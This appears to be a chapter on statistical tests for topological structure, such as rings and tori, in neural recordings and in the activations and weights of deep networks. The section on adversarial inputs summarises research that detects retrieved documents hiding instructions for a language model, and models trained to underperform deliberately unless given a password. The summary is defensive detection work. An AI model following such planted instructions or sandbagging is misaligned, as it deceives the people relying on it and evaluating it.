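Failing to find a shape is weak evidence against it unless the method usually finds the shape when it is present. Suppose a method finds a torus in 30 percent of simulated recordings that have one and in 5 percent of those that do not. A failure is then 70 percent likely if there is a torus and 95 percent likely if there is not, so it lowers the odds of a torus by only about a quarter. If the method found the torus in 95 percent of the recordings that have one, a failure would lower the odds by a factor of 19. In Gardner and colleagues' recordings, module S1 had 72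 cells and showed no torus during sleep. Judging how strongly this counts against a torus would require simulating 72 cells with toroidal activity at their sleeping firing rates and measuring how often the method finds the torus.

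## Testing a manifold claim against null models

Simulating recordings that contain a torus shows how often a method would detect it. An analyst also needs to know how often the method would detect a torus when there is none. This requires a null model, which consists of artificial or shuffled datasets, called surrogates, that keep some features of the recording but lack the structure in question.

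Comparing data with a null model tests only for what the null model removes. If a bar in the data's barcode outlasts every bar in the surrogates' barcodes, the cause could be any property of the data that the surrogates lack. *Topology as a Language for Emergent Organization in Complex Systems* (2026) warns that without well-matched null models, topology risks "becoming strongest where the null is weakest".

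### What each null model keeps and breaks

| Null model | Keeps | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Roll each spike train in time by its own random amount, wrapping the end round to the start | Each neuron's firing rate, rhythm and smoothness | All timing between neurons, and between neurons and behaviour |
| Jitter each spike by a small random time | Spike counts and slow changes in rate, including shared ones | Coordination finer than the jitter |
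| Permute labels, such as headings, across time bins | The whole point cloud | The link between activity and behaviour |
| Permute trials of the same condition, separately for each neuron | Each neuron's average response to each condition | Fluctuations that neurons share within a trial |
| Draw maximum-entropy surrogates | Means, and covariances across time, neurons and conditions | Structure beyond those means and covariances |

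Permuting labels can test a decoder or a label-guided embedding, but not a barcode, which does not depend on labels. The dispute over CEBRA showed that shuffling labels and shuffling activity can give different results. Two unrelated signals that both change slowly often correlate by chance within one session. If the labels change slowly, permuting single time bins removes the slowness that makes this likely, while circularly shifting the whole label series preserves it.

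Permuting trials within each condition preserves any ring that comes from tuning alone, because each neuron still responds to each condition as before. A ring that survives the permutation may be real, but it does not depend on fluctuations shared between neurons.

### Maximum-entropy surrogates

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) designed their surrogates to test whether structure in a population is just a by-product of simpler features. *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits* (Li, 2018) lists three such features: single-neuron tuning, correlations in firing rates over time, and correlations in responses across neurons.

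The method starts from an array with one entry for each time, neuron and condition. It subtracts the means and calculates a covariance matrix for each of the three dimensions. For instance, the covariance between two times is the sum of the products of their entries over all neurons and conditions. The method then draws surrogates from the maximum-entropy distribution with the same expected means and covariances, which is the one with the least additional structure. Analysts can also match only some of the covariances to see which account for a result. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* used surrogates that matched time alone, time and neurons, or all three.

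A ring can be distinguished from surrogate data with the same covariances. If neurons have cosine tuning for heading, their population vectors form a flat circle. The surrogates form a Gaussian cloud in the same plane, densest in the middle, where the real data have a hole. They have the same participation ratio as the data but no persistent loop.

Gaussian surrogates can have negative firing rates, and they lack the skewed distributions of neurons that are usually silent. Real data may therefore differ from them for reasons unrelated to a manifold. The test result also depends on the number of neurons. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* reports rotations in neural activity that were significant against such surrogates but lost significance with fewer neurons.

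### Rejecting independence is not finding a torus

A bar longer than those from 1,000 rolled surrogates is good evidence that the neurons do not fire independently, but many kinds of coordination could produce such a bar.

Suppose a population switches abruptly between three states, and each state sometimes follows each of the others. The point cloud consists of three clusters. Smoothing over time adds points along the straight lines between them, which creates a loop in the shape of a triangle. Although the neurons encode no angle, this loop could easily persist longer than those in rolled surrogates, and it could also persist longer than those in Gaussian surrogates with matched covariances. The circular coordinate would reveal the problem, because the activity would spend nearly all its time at three angles.

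A bar can also be longer in the real data than in the null data just because the real point cloud is larger. If 100 z-scored neurons fire independently, the variance along even the leading principal axes is not far above 1. If the real data have a variance of 10 along those axes, distances along them are about three times as large, and all the bars, including false ones, are about three times as long. Cosine distance, which Gardner and colleagues used, largely avoids this problem.

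Changing the null model can reverse a conclusion. In *A Null Model for Assessing Mapper-Based Subtype Claims*, Topaz (2026) tested results from Mapper, a topological method that summarises a dataset as a graph of overlapping clusters. Researchers often interpret dense groups in the graph as distinct subtypes, for example of a cancer. Topaz surveyed 13 published analyses and found that only one used a null model for the graph, and that model removed all correlations. Topaz instead drew surrogate datasets from a Gaussian with the same covariances as the data and reanalysed four cases. None remained significant after Topaz accounted for a few outliers. Correlations alone could have produced the reported groups, although the subtypes may still exist.

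The case for a torus in grid cells therefore depends less on the rolled surrogates than on how the two angles map onto the floor, the cells' stable positions on the torus, and the cup product. Few other forms of coordination would produce all three results.

### Deciding which bars are long enough

The largest-gap rule, which Kang and colleagues used, counts two loops if the bars have lengths of 5, 4.9 and 1. But it counts one loop if the lengths are 1.3, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, even if all four bars are noise. The rule always counts at least one bar and gives no error rate. Otter and colleagues also caution that short bars are not always noise.

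Confidence sets do provide an error rate. *Confidence sets for persistence diagrams* (Fasy, Lecci and colleagues, 2013) uses the stability theorem to bound how far each bar could be from its true position. The bound depends on H, the largest distance from any point on the manifold to the nearest data point. By the same reasoning as in the hexagon example, only a bar longer than 4H must be real. For six points evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, H is 0.52, and the loop bar of 0.73 is below the threshold of 2.07. With 12 points, H is 0.26, and the loop bar of 1.21 exceeds the threshold of 1.04.

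The analyst has to estimate H. One way is to draw many small subsamples and measure the distance from each to the data point farthest from it. Doubling the 95th percentile of these distances gives a cautious upper bound on H. The theory assumes that the points are independent draws from a smooth closed manifold, with no noise and no unvisited parts.

Neural recordings violate these assumptions. After 50-millisecond Gaussian smoothing, noise in population vectors 50 milliseconds apart has a correlation of about 0.78. The animal's position or heading also changes slowly, so 15,000 time bins may contain only a few hundred separate visits to parts of the manifold. A subsample with more points than that will lie close to almost all the data, which makes the estimate of H too small and lets false bars pass. Leaving out whole minutes or laps instead of single bins reduces the problem.

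Fasy and colleagues apply the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement, to a different barcode that tracks holes in a smoothed estimate of the points' density. This method handles outliers much better. But estimating density takes far more data in higher dimensions, so the method is better suited to a few principal components than to a hundred neurons. *On the Bootstrap for Persistence Diagrams and Landscapes* (2013) left open how to calculate the power of such tests, meaning how often they would detect a real hole.

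Another way to limit the effect of outliers is to compute barcodes for many small subsamples and take the median of their distances from a reference barcode. Blumberg, Gal and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Statistics, Hypothesis Testing, and Confidence Intervals for Persistent Homology*, prove that this median stays bounded as long as more than half the subsamples contain no outliers. With subsamples of 100 points, a recording of 15,000 points could gain about 100 outliers before the guarantee failed.

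### A universal null distribution

Bobrowski and Skraba (2023), in *A universal null-distribution for topological data analysis*, propose a test that needs no surrogates. They measure each bar by π, the scale where it ends divided by the scale where it begins. They found that after a simple transformation, the ratios of noise bars followed almost the same distribution in nearly every dataset they tried. For the Vietoris–Rips complex, their formula for the p-value simplifies to

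p = exp(−0.56 log π / G),

where G is the geometric mean of log π over all bars of the same dimension. To correct for testing every bar, they divide the significance threshold by the number of bars (the Bonferroni correction).

Suppose a barcode has 1,000 loop bars and G is 0.05, so a typical noise bar ends about 5 percent above the scale where it begins. The corrected p-value threshold is 0.05/1,000, and a bar must end at at least 2.4 times its starting scale to pass. Squaring all the distances doubles both log π and G, so the p-values stay the same.

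The evidence for the formula is experimental. The formula fitted independent samples from many shapes, and also dependent points from a random path and a chaotic system. Independence may therefore not be essential. The formula also fitted image patches, audio and sentence embeddings, but it failed for evenly spaced points, such as a slightly disturbed grid. Farthest-point sampling makes landmarks more evenly spaced, so p-values for recordings thinned this way are suspect.

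High-dimensional noise also makes the test less sensitive. In the earlier example of a noisy circle in 50 dimensions, even the idealised loop bar has a ratio of only 1.2. Among 1,000 bars, it would pass only if G were about 0.01.

Bobrowski and Škraba (2026), in *A Universal Law of Large Numbers for Extreme Cycles*, proved that the largest ratio noise can produce for loops grows in proportion to log n / log log n, where n is the expected number of points. For a broad class of distributions, the constant depends only on the dimension of the space. From 1,200 to 15,000 points, this ratio grows by about 17 percent. The ratio for a real loop on a noise-free surface should grow as √n, or by a factor of about 3.5 over the same range. More data should therefore separate real loops from false ones, unless noise off the surface stops small gaps from closing. The proof covers independent points and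 the Čech complex, which fills in a group of points only when balls of equal radius centered on them share a point. The result is still a conjecture for the Vietoris–Rips complex.

A significant bar may still come from a shape without a hole. Bobrowski and Skraba (2022), in *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams*, drew 1,000 points from a flat ring of outer radius 1 with a strip cut out. The cut ring has no hole, but their test often found one when the strip was very narrow. It reliably rejected the false loop only when the strip was about 0.15 wide. Similarly, an arc of neural activity that almost closes could be mistaken for a ring.

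### Many bars and many recordings

Comparing each real bar with the longest bar in every surrogate corrects for the number of bars in one barcode, but not for the number of recordings. Testing two loops and a cavity in each of 27 recordings makes 81 tests. To meet a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/81, a bar would have to be longer than the longest bar in each of at least 1,619 surrogates.

Vejdemo-Johansson and Mukherjee (2019), in *Multiple testing with persistent homology*, describe a test in which the number of simulation rounds need not increase with the number of recordings. For each recording, they simulate point clouds of the same size and find the longest bar in each. They standardise the simulated lengths and the real one by subtracting the simulated mean and dividing by the simulated standard deviation. Each round of simulation contributes one number, the largest standardised length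 across all the recordings. If the largest real value exceeds 95 percent of these numbers, at least one recording has more structure than the null model.

Researchers can use surrogates to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of positive results that are false. If 10 of 27 recordings exceed a threshold and 1 percent of surrogates do, the estimated rate is 0.01/(10/27), or 2.7 percent.

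Their null model scatters points evenly in a box, so it is too easy to reject when the neurons are correlated at all. The same correction can be used with better surrogates, as long as the standardised lengths have similar distributions across recordings.

### Structure that the analysis creates

PCA can turn unrelated drift into an orderly curve. If the firing rates of many neurons drift independently, each taking a small random step in every time bin, the principal components over time are close to cosine waves. Component k goes through k half-cycles during the session, and its share of the variance is proportional to 1/k². The first component therefore accounts for about 61 percent of the variance and the second for 15 percent, which looks like a low-dimensional signal. Plotting the second component against the first gives a horseshoe. Plotting the third against the second gives a curve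 that crosses itself and encloses a loop, although the data have no circular structure.

In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss Shinn's work on such phantom oscillations and warn that an intuitive picture from dimensionality reduction can mislead. A real gradual change, such as learning, can also produce a horseshoe. Rolled surrogates control poorly for drift because wrapping the end of each spike train round to the start puts a jump at a different time in each neuron. Surrogates that match the covariances across time are better.

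Selecting time points can also create a ring. In a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, about a third of the points lie more than 1.5 standard deviations from the centre. If an analyst keeps only those points, perhaps because they seem to have the strongest signal, the remaining points form a ring with a large hole. Scaling every vector to length one has a similar effect. Applying the same selection and scaling to the surrogates would produce a ring in them too, revealing that these steps can create one.

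Choosing settings by how clear the result looks makes false positives more likely. An analyst who tries eight different numbers of principal components, each with a 5 percent chance of producing a false torus, would have a 34 percent chance of at least one if the results were independent. The true figure is lower because all eight analyses use the same data, but it can be well above 5 percent. Humphries shows that innocuous-looking choices about dimension reduction can support either the view that it is just a convenient tool or the view that it reflects how the brain works. Humphries therefore turns to evidence that does not depend on dimension reduction.

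### A worked protocol

Suppose an analyst has three recordings of the same 80 neurons in a freely moving mouse and suspects that their activity forms a ring that tracks the mouse's heading.

1. **Fix the hypothesis and settings.** The analyst uses the first session to choose the smoothing, time points, number of components, distance and decision rule. The written prediction for the other two sessions is one connected piece, one loop, no cavity and an intrinsic dimension near one. Simulated rings show whether these settings would usually detect a real one.

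2. **Choose a null model for each rival explanation.** Rolled spike trains represent independent firing. Gaussian surrogates with matched covariances across neurons and time represent correlation, smoothness and drift. Simulated neurons that share only the recorded rises and falls in overall activity represent changes in arousal. A simulated population that jumps between a few states represents switching. The ring has to beat all four null models, so the analyst does not need to correct for having used four.

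3. **Rerun the whole analysis on every surrogate.** This includes smoothing, selecting time points, PCA and choosing landmarks. If the analyst searched over settings, each surrogate gets the same search. With 999 surrogates, the p-value is (1 + m)/1,000, where m is the number whose longest loop bar is at least as long as the real one. At 12 seconds per barcode, as in Damrich and colleagues' tests, four null models take about 13 hours per session. Cavities take much longer to compute, but even 19 surrogates allow a p-value of 0.05.

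4. **Test held-out sessions and neurons.** The analyst applies the fixed settings to the second and third sessions. Splitting the neurons into two groups of 40 and computing an angle from each gives a further check. The two angles should agree, apart from their zero points and directions, much better than when the analyst rolls one series of angles against the other.

5. **Test an independent prediction.** The angle should follow the measured heading, which played no part in computing it. If the claim is that the circuit maintains the ring internally, the neurons should also keep their order around the ring during REM sleep.

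## Persistent homology on the activations and weights of deep networks

The protocol for testing a suspected heading ring also works on an artificial network, and some of its steps become easier. The analyst can record every unit in a layer, so no unrecorded units complicate the result, and can easily run more inputs. The same input gives the same activations every time, apart from rounding, so there is no spiking noise to smooth. The analyst can also alter an activation and see how the output changes, which neuroscientists can rarely do with precision.

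Other steps become harder. A layer usually carries many features, such as a text's topic, tone and grammar. Variation in the other features can hide a loop that belongs to one feature because, like noise, it makes the distances between population vectors more alike. A foraging animal faces most headings within an hour, but a collection of texts may cover one part of a manifold densely and miss another. A few units with very large activations can also dominate the distances. If one unit in a layer of 4,096 has a standard deviation 100 times that of each of the others, it supplies about 71 percent of the average squared distance between population vectors.

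### Betti numbers through the layers of a classifier

In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) trained small networks to separate two classes of points arranged in shapes they had designed.

| Class a | Class b | b₀, b₁, b₂ of a | b₀, b₁, b₂ of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine disks | A larger disk with nine holes, which the disks fill | 9, 0, 0 | 1, 9, 0 |
| Nine solid rings | Nine solid rings, each linked with one from class a | 9, 9, 0 | 9, 9, 0 |
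| Nine spheres | A larger sphere around each one and a ball inside it | 9, 0, 9 | 18, 0, 9 |

Most of the networks had four to ten layers of 15 to 50 units. Each unit applied one of three activation functions to its summed input x: the hyperbolic tangent, tanh(x); the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(x, 0); or the leaky ReLU, max(x, 0.2x). The team trained at least 30 networks of each design until they made no errors on the training points and almost none on new ones.

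They measured distance as the number of links on the shortest path through a neighbour graph, which makes layers of different widths comparable. They chose the number of neighbours (14 or 35) and the scale so that the input points gave the correct Betti numbers, then kept both settings for every layer. They could do this only because they knew the input's shape. Knowing the shape also let them compute homology at a single scale, but this still took far more computing time than the training.

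The Betti numbers fell through the layers, and each class nearly always ended as one piece with no holes. They fell faster with ReLU than with leaky ReLU or tanh. In shallower networks, most of the change came in the last layers. The 2023 survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* adds that narrow layers seemed to simplify the data faster than wide ones. It also reports that in the real datasets, the number and length of the bars fell from layer to layer.

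The end point is expected, because training pushes each class towards its own end of the output scale. Naitzat and colleagues' explanation of how the networks reach it is incomplete. They argue that ReLU can change topology because it sends all negative values to zero, which can collapse part of a shape to a point. Tanh is continuous and never gives two inputs the same output, so it preserves topology in exact arithmetic, and they attribute the changes in tanh networks to rounding. But leaky ReLU never gives two inputs the same output either, and the Betti numbers fell in those networks too. A weight matrix can flatten a shape, but a typical matrix between two layers of 15 units does not, so the true topology was probably intact in the middle layers of the leaky ReLU networks. The measured Betti numbers could still fall if the network changed the geometry, moving separate pieces so close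 together that the neighbour graph joined them.

Later results differ on how general the pattern is. Suresh and colleagues (2023) also found that Betti numbers decrease with depth. Wheeler and colleagues used a different summary of the barcodes and found that topological complexity did not fall at every layer and often rose during training.

### What component bars measure

Much of the later work relies on the bars for connected components, which contain less information than the word "topology" suggests. The edges that end these bars form the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. In the hexagon example, the tree is five of the six sides. The component bars therefore list the tree's edge lengths, and their average measures the spread between neighbouring points.

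*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) describes a visualisation tool of the same name that uses only these bars. The tool shows how clusters of population vectors merge as the scale grows and colours them by class, so a user can see at which layer a classifier separates its classes. Athreya and Rosen also use it to examine the effects of noisy inputs and model compression. They deliberately leave out loops, because a loop would describe the shape of one class's cloud and not its separation from the others. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it means HOLE cannot identify a ring or a torus. It also tracks the same merging as single-linkage clustering, a standard method that joins the two closest clusters at each step.

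### Following loops through a language model

In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) applied zigzag persistence across the layers of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. A related team used the same method across time on videos of mouse visual cortex. Gardinazzi's team represented each prompt as one point per layer, using the last token's vector. In each layer, they linked every point to its four nearest neighbours, filled in the cliques, and recorded which loops survived into the next layer.

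Many loops appeared in the early layers and soon vanished. Loops that formed in the middle layers lasted longest, and many new ones formed in the last two or three layers. Gardinazzi and colleagues interpret this as the model rearranging the prompts early, then keeping their relative positions stable, and finally rearranging them again to produce the output.

With these loops, the team measured how quickly the prompts change neighbours, not the shape of a manifold. With 500 prompts and four neighbours each, the graph can have up to 2,000 links and so up to 1,501 independent loops before any triangles fill them. The team chose four neighbours because that number gave the most holes. A simpler statistic, the share of each prompt's nearest neighbours that stay the same from one layer to the next, might well show the same phases.

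Their practical test was pruning, which means deleting layers that a model can do without. They removed the layers where loops were most likely to persist, and compared this with removing the same number of layers chosen by two simpler measures of how little a layer changes its input. The two simpler measures always picked the same layers. Across 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the topological choice gave higher accuracy in five, equal accuracy in three and lower accuracy in three. Its average advantage was 0.9 percentage points, but this came from a single result, Mistral's score on the MMLU knowledge test (53.2 percent against 38.2). Without that result, the simpler measures averaged about half a point higher.

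Gardinazzi and colleagues came closer to identifying a shape in a small example. They gave Mistral 12 prompts that asked which month comes four months after a given one, and linked each point to its two nearest neighbours. The vectors for the month's name had a loop from layer 5 to layer 14, and the vectors at the end of the prompt had one from layer 21 to layer 32. The prompts differed only in the month, which removes most of the competing features. But the loops are weak evidence, because a graph in which every point has at least two links must contain closed paths, and some of these would often be unfilled even if the points were random. The evidence would be stronger if the months followed calendar order around the loop. Other researchers have tested circles like this one more directly.

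### Barcodes of adversarial inputs

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) asked whether barcodes change when someone tampers with a language model's input or training. In their main dataset, each input combined a user's request with a retrieved document, and some documents contained hidden instructions. They studied six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they drew 64 groups of 4,096 clean inputs and 64 groups of 4,096 adversarial ones, and computed a barcode for each group. They summarised each barcode with 41 numbers, such as the average length of the loop bars, and kept the few that were not strongly correlated with one another.

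A logistic regression on these numbers separated clean groups from adversarial ones with 100 percent accuracy at every layer Fay and colleagues tested. For comparison, they also trained linear classifiers on Mistral's activations. The best, linear discriminant analysis, was 99.5 percent accurate at layer 1 and 100 percent accurate at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32.

The comparison gives the barcodes an advantage, because the linear methods had to classify single inputs while the barcode method classified groups of thousands. Suppose some quantity differs on average between clean and adversarial inputs by a tenth of a standard deviation. Classifying a single input by this quantity would be correct about 52 percent of the time, but classifying a group of 4,096 inputs by their average would be correct more than 99.9 percent of the time. The training and test groups also shared many inputs, because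 the 64 groups of 4,096 for each class took 262,144 draws from a dataset of about 62,000 inputs in total. The linear result is therefore more impressive, and it is also more useful for detecting an attack on a single input.

Fay and colleagues found that the most informative barcode statistic at every layer of Mistral was the average length of the bars for connected components, which was greater for adversarial inputs. The point clouds from adversarial inputs also tended to have fewer loops, which formed at larger scales and lasted longer. The team calls this pattern topological compression, though the adversarial clouds were more spread out.

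A difference in spread alone could explain much of the pattern. At layers 16, 24 and 32 of Mistral, the loops in adversarial clouds started later by 0.24, 0.57 and 14.7 on average, and their bars were longer by 0.005, 0.012 and 0.32. The increase in length is about 2 percent of the delay at each layer. Enlarging a cloud uniformly would produce this ratio if its typical loop bar were 2 percent as long as the scale at which it starts. Fay and colleagues also found that a much simpler quantity, the average cosine distance between the changes that different inputs caused in the activations, was usually greater for adversarial inputs in deeper layers. Uniform enlargement leaves the number of loops unchanged, so it cannot explain the difference in that number. But that difference was less consistent. Its direction varied across the layers of the largest model and reversed in the last layer of the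 smallest.

In a second experiment, Fay and colleagues tested models they had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Llama 3 followed the expected pattern, with loops appearing later when the model was underperforming. In Mistral the direction reversed at layers 16, 24 and 32, which weakens the claim of a common signature across kinds of attack. The team used the barcodes as inputs to a classifier and did not identify a shape or try to interpret what any loop represents.

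### Barcodes during fine-tuning

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) uses similar summaries to follow four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. The researchers fine-tuned each model on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers or both. At each saved checkpoint, they ran 250 prompts for each of three conditions (helpful, harmful and benign) and drew 64 overlapping subsamples of 160 points. They computed components and loops but not cavities.

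The barcodes changed most in the first third of training. This concentration was significant in 11 of 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with the same checkpoints in shuffled order. Three simpler statistics showed the same early burst: the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between points. They then settled, while the distance between successive loop barcodes stayed higher for longer. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that the barcodes detect further reorganisation. That may be right, but a distance between barcodes adds up small changes in every bar, so slight movements of individual points can raise it even if they cancel out in the centre and the variance.

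A control with random data shows that a single number may reflect little structure. A Gaussian cloud with as many points and dimensions as the real clouds had about 238 loop bars, although a Gaussian distribution has no loops. The persistence entropy of its component bars, which measures how equal their lengths are, was about 5.07. This is close to the maximum of ln 159 for a cloud of 160 points, which has 159 finite component bars. The random cloud's component bars were therefore nearly equal in length, as expected in a space with thousands of dimensions. The fine-tuned models had entropies close to this value.

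The evidence that different training data leave different topological signatures is weak. For the early burst, the team repeated the training with three random seeds and found no significant difference between the helpful, harmless and mixed runs (p-values from 0.92 to 0.998). The reported differences appear mainly at the end of training, where there was only one run of each kind, so they could be ordinary variation between runs. Malhotra and colleagues warn that treating overlapping subsamples as independent greatly inflates significance, and base their conclusions on effect sizes instead.

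They also compared when the barcodes changed with when the models' output probabilities changed. In five of nine runs, the barcodes changed fastest one checkpoint (five training steps) before the outputs did, and in the other four both changed fastest at the same time, so the barcodes gave at most a very short early warning.

### Ambiguous questions

In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect questions that have no single answer because the question is ambiguous or lacks information. They built a separate point cloud for each prompt, with one point per token. They computed three numbers from the component bars and four from the loop bars of one layer's cloud, then trained a logistic regression on all seven. They tested eight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The main baseline was a classifier that used the activations of seven selected units.

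| Task | Seven barcode numbers | Seven units |
|---|---|---|
| Clear or ambiguous question | 78.60 | 75.51 |
| Nine types of question | 39.44 | 36.64 |

The scores are averages over the models of macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives each class equal weight. The average gains were about three points, but results varied a good deal between models. On the first task, the barcode numbers did better in five of the eight models. On the second, they did better in seven, although asking the model to classify the question beat both methods in three.

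On the first task, the barcode scores ranged only from 78.0 to 79.3 across models, whereas the seven-unit scores ranged from 66.5 to 83.6. This suggests that the barcode numbers reflect something about the question that any model would preserve, and its length is an obvious candidate. One of the seven numbers is the share of the total component-bar length that belongs to the five longest bars. If all the bars were equal, this share would be 56 percent for a question of 10 tokens and 26 percent for one of 20. The dataset pairs clear questions with ambiguous versions of them, and removing an ambiguity usually takes extra words. Jiang and colleagues do not include the number of tokens or the average distance between them as baselines. Until someone tests these, the result is not good evidence that topology matters. A classifier that used the whole layer would also be a stronger baseline than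 one limited to seven units.

Jiang and colleagues then used the seven numbers to improve the models' answers. For each question, they found training questions with similar barcode numbers, some that the model had handled well and some that it had answered too directly. They added the average difference in activation between the two groups to the model's activations. On questions that two models had originally handled badly, this produced an acceptable response 55.6 percent of the time on the first dataset and 46.7 percent on the second, compared with 22.3 and 32.6 percent for a method based on seven units. The seven-unit method applied one fixed direction to every question, so the gain may come from tailoring the direction to each question. Choosing the similar questions by ordinary distance between activations would test whether the barcodes contribute anything.

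### Neural persistence of the weights

Persistent homology can also describe a network's weights, which do not depend on the choice of inputs. Rieck and colleagues introduced neural persistence in 2019. It treats the units in two adjacent layers as points and the weights between them as links. The analyst takes the absolute value of each weight and divides it by the largest in the network, so every weight lies between 0 and 1. All the units are present from the start, at a value of 1, and links enter from strongest to weakest. A link of weight w that joins two separate pieces gives a bar of length 1 − w. Neural persistence is the square root of the sum of the squared bar lengths, divided by its largest possible value and averaged over the layers.

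Suppose two input units connect to two output units. The first input's weights are 1 and 0.8, and the second's are 0.5 and 0.2. The links with weights 1, 0.8 and 0.5 join all four units, so the bars have lengths 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and the value before rescaling is 0.54. The link with weight 0.2 closes a loop and does not affect the value.

Rieck and colleagues proposed using neural persistence to decide when to stop training. *Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) later showed, by theory and experiment, that neural persistence depends mainly on the variance of the weights and on how concentrated the large weights are on particular units. Concentration matters because a unit without a large weight can join the rest only through a small one, which gives a long bar. In linear classifiers, which have a single layer of weights, this concentration differed between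 datasets, so neural persistence contained some information beyond the variance. In deep feed-forward networks, it added little to the variance, which takes much less computation. The paper proposes an extension, deep graph persistence, and uses it to detect when a network's inputs no longer resemble its training data.

### The dimension of a training path

Training moves a network along a path through a space with one axis per weight. Birdal and colleagues proposed in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021) that the dimension of this path predicts the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. They estimate the dimension from component bars, whose lengths match the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree. If n points lie evenly on a d-dimensional set, the spacing between neighbours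 shrinks as n^(−1/d). The tree has n − 1 edges, so its total length grows roughly as n^(1−1/d). A plot of total length against n on logarithmic axes then has slope m = 1 − 1/d, which gives d = 1/(1 − m). For example, a slope of 0.5 means two dimensions. The path of a noisy training process can be a fractal, so d need not be a whole number.

Earlier experiments found that a lower fractal dimension of the path a network's weights take during training went with a smaller generalisation gap. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, tested this correlation statistically and found that it is confounded by hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. A change in learning rate, for example, might alter both the path's dimension and the generalisation gap without either affecting the other. They also found that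 the dimension failed to predict generalisation in networks that started training from poor initial weights, and that the dimension measures show double descent as models grow, meaning that they fall, rise and fall again, a pattern better known from test error. Tan and colleagues do not rule out a causal link between dimension and generalisation, but the original correlation is not good evidence for one.

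### A shape made of neurons

Neural persistence and the dimension of a training path both use only component bars, so neither can detect a hole. *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning* (2025) looks for holes by treating each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its weights. In one experiment, each neuron had three weights, and the neurons started on the surface of a sphere. Training preserved the sphere's Betti numbers at small learning rates, but the topology could change at large ones. Small learning rates probably preserve the topology because the same rule updates every neuron in the layer. When the steps are small, neurons with similar weights move together and those with different weights stay apart, so training stretches the surface without tearing or gluing it.

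The Betti numbers describe a shape in this case because the researchers built that shape into the network before training. Neurons in an ordinary network usually start as a random cloud with no holes, and each has hundreds or thousands of weights, so training has no comparable shape to preserve or destroy.

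## Curved features and dynamics in artificial networks

Researchers used sparse autoencoders, PCA and regression on a known variable, rather than persistent homology, to find the best-supported curved shapes in artificial networks. They then changed the activations to see whether the model's output depended on the shape.

### Circles for days and months

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary. Training keeps most of these weights at zero, so each vector uses only a few directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept.

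Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to look for concepts that need more than one direction. A concept laid out on a circle needs two, because its coordinates constrain each other however the axes are rotated. An SAE should represent such a concept with several similar directions, so the team grouped the dictionary's directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and applied PCA. In GPT-2, an early language model, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Other groups arranged the months and the years of the twentieth century in the same way. In Mistral 7B, the team found circles for days and months.

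The circle usually lay in the second and third components. The first component measured how strongly the concept was present and set the circle's radius, so the whole shape was closer to a cone, like the one formed by neural activity in the thalamus of sleeping mice.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues had them complete prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts right, and Mistral got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right despite having both circles, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

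For the two larger models, the team fitted a linear probe from the first five principal components to positions on a circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation with one from a question about the other day. When they moved the point to other angles and radii in Mistral, the answer depended on the angle.

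The probe alone is weak evidence for a circle. Seven points have only six independent differences. If the five components captured only differences between days, a linear map could therefore reproduce on average five sixths of a perfect circle's variance, even with the days placed at random. The SAE groups and the PCA plots are better evidence because neither used the calendar order. In layer 8 of Mistral, the plane from the SAE group worked nearly as well as the probe's plane. The SAE plane also worked in layer 6, where the probe trained on layer 8 failed.

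### Seven states or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also proposed that the circle represents time continuously. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts but concluded that the days behave more like seven separate states.

Researchers fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B and moved the activation along it in equal steps. In layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. In layer 28, near the end of the network, the output changed more smoothly. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) had reported a close match between distances along fitted curves and changes in output,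 but its weekday experiments also intervened at a late layer.

The gaps between days did not seem to hold any other information either:

- Stating the hour moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "notably dusty" moved it by similar amounts.
- Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of an hour by about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.
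- Prompts that were evenly split between two days moved the point towards the centre of the ring instead of round it.

It would have been easy to miss this distinction with persistent homology. Seven tight clusters at the corners of a regular heptagon of radius 1 give a loop bar from 0.87 to 1.95, which would look like good evidence for a ring. The gaps would show up in the component bars, six of which last until 0.87, whereas the components of a well-sampled ring merge at a much smaller scale.

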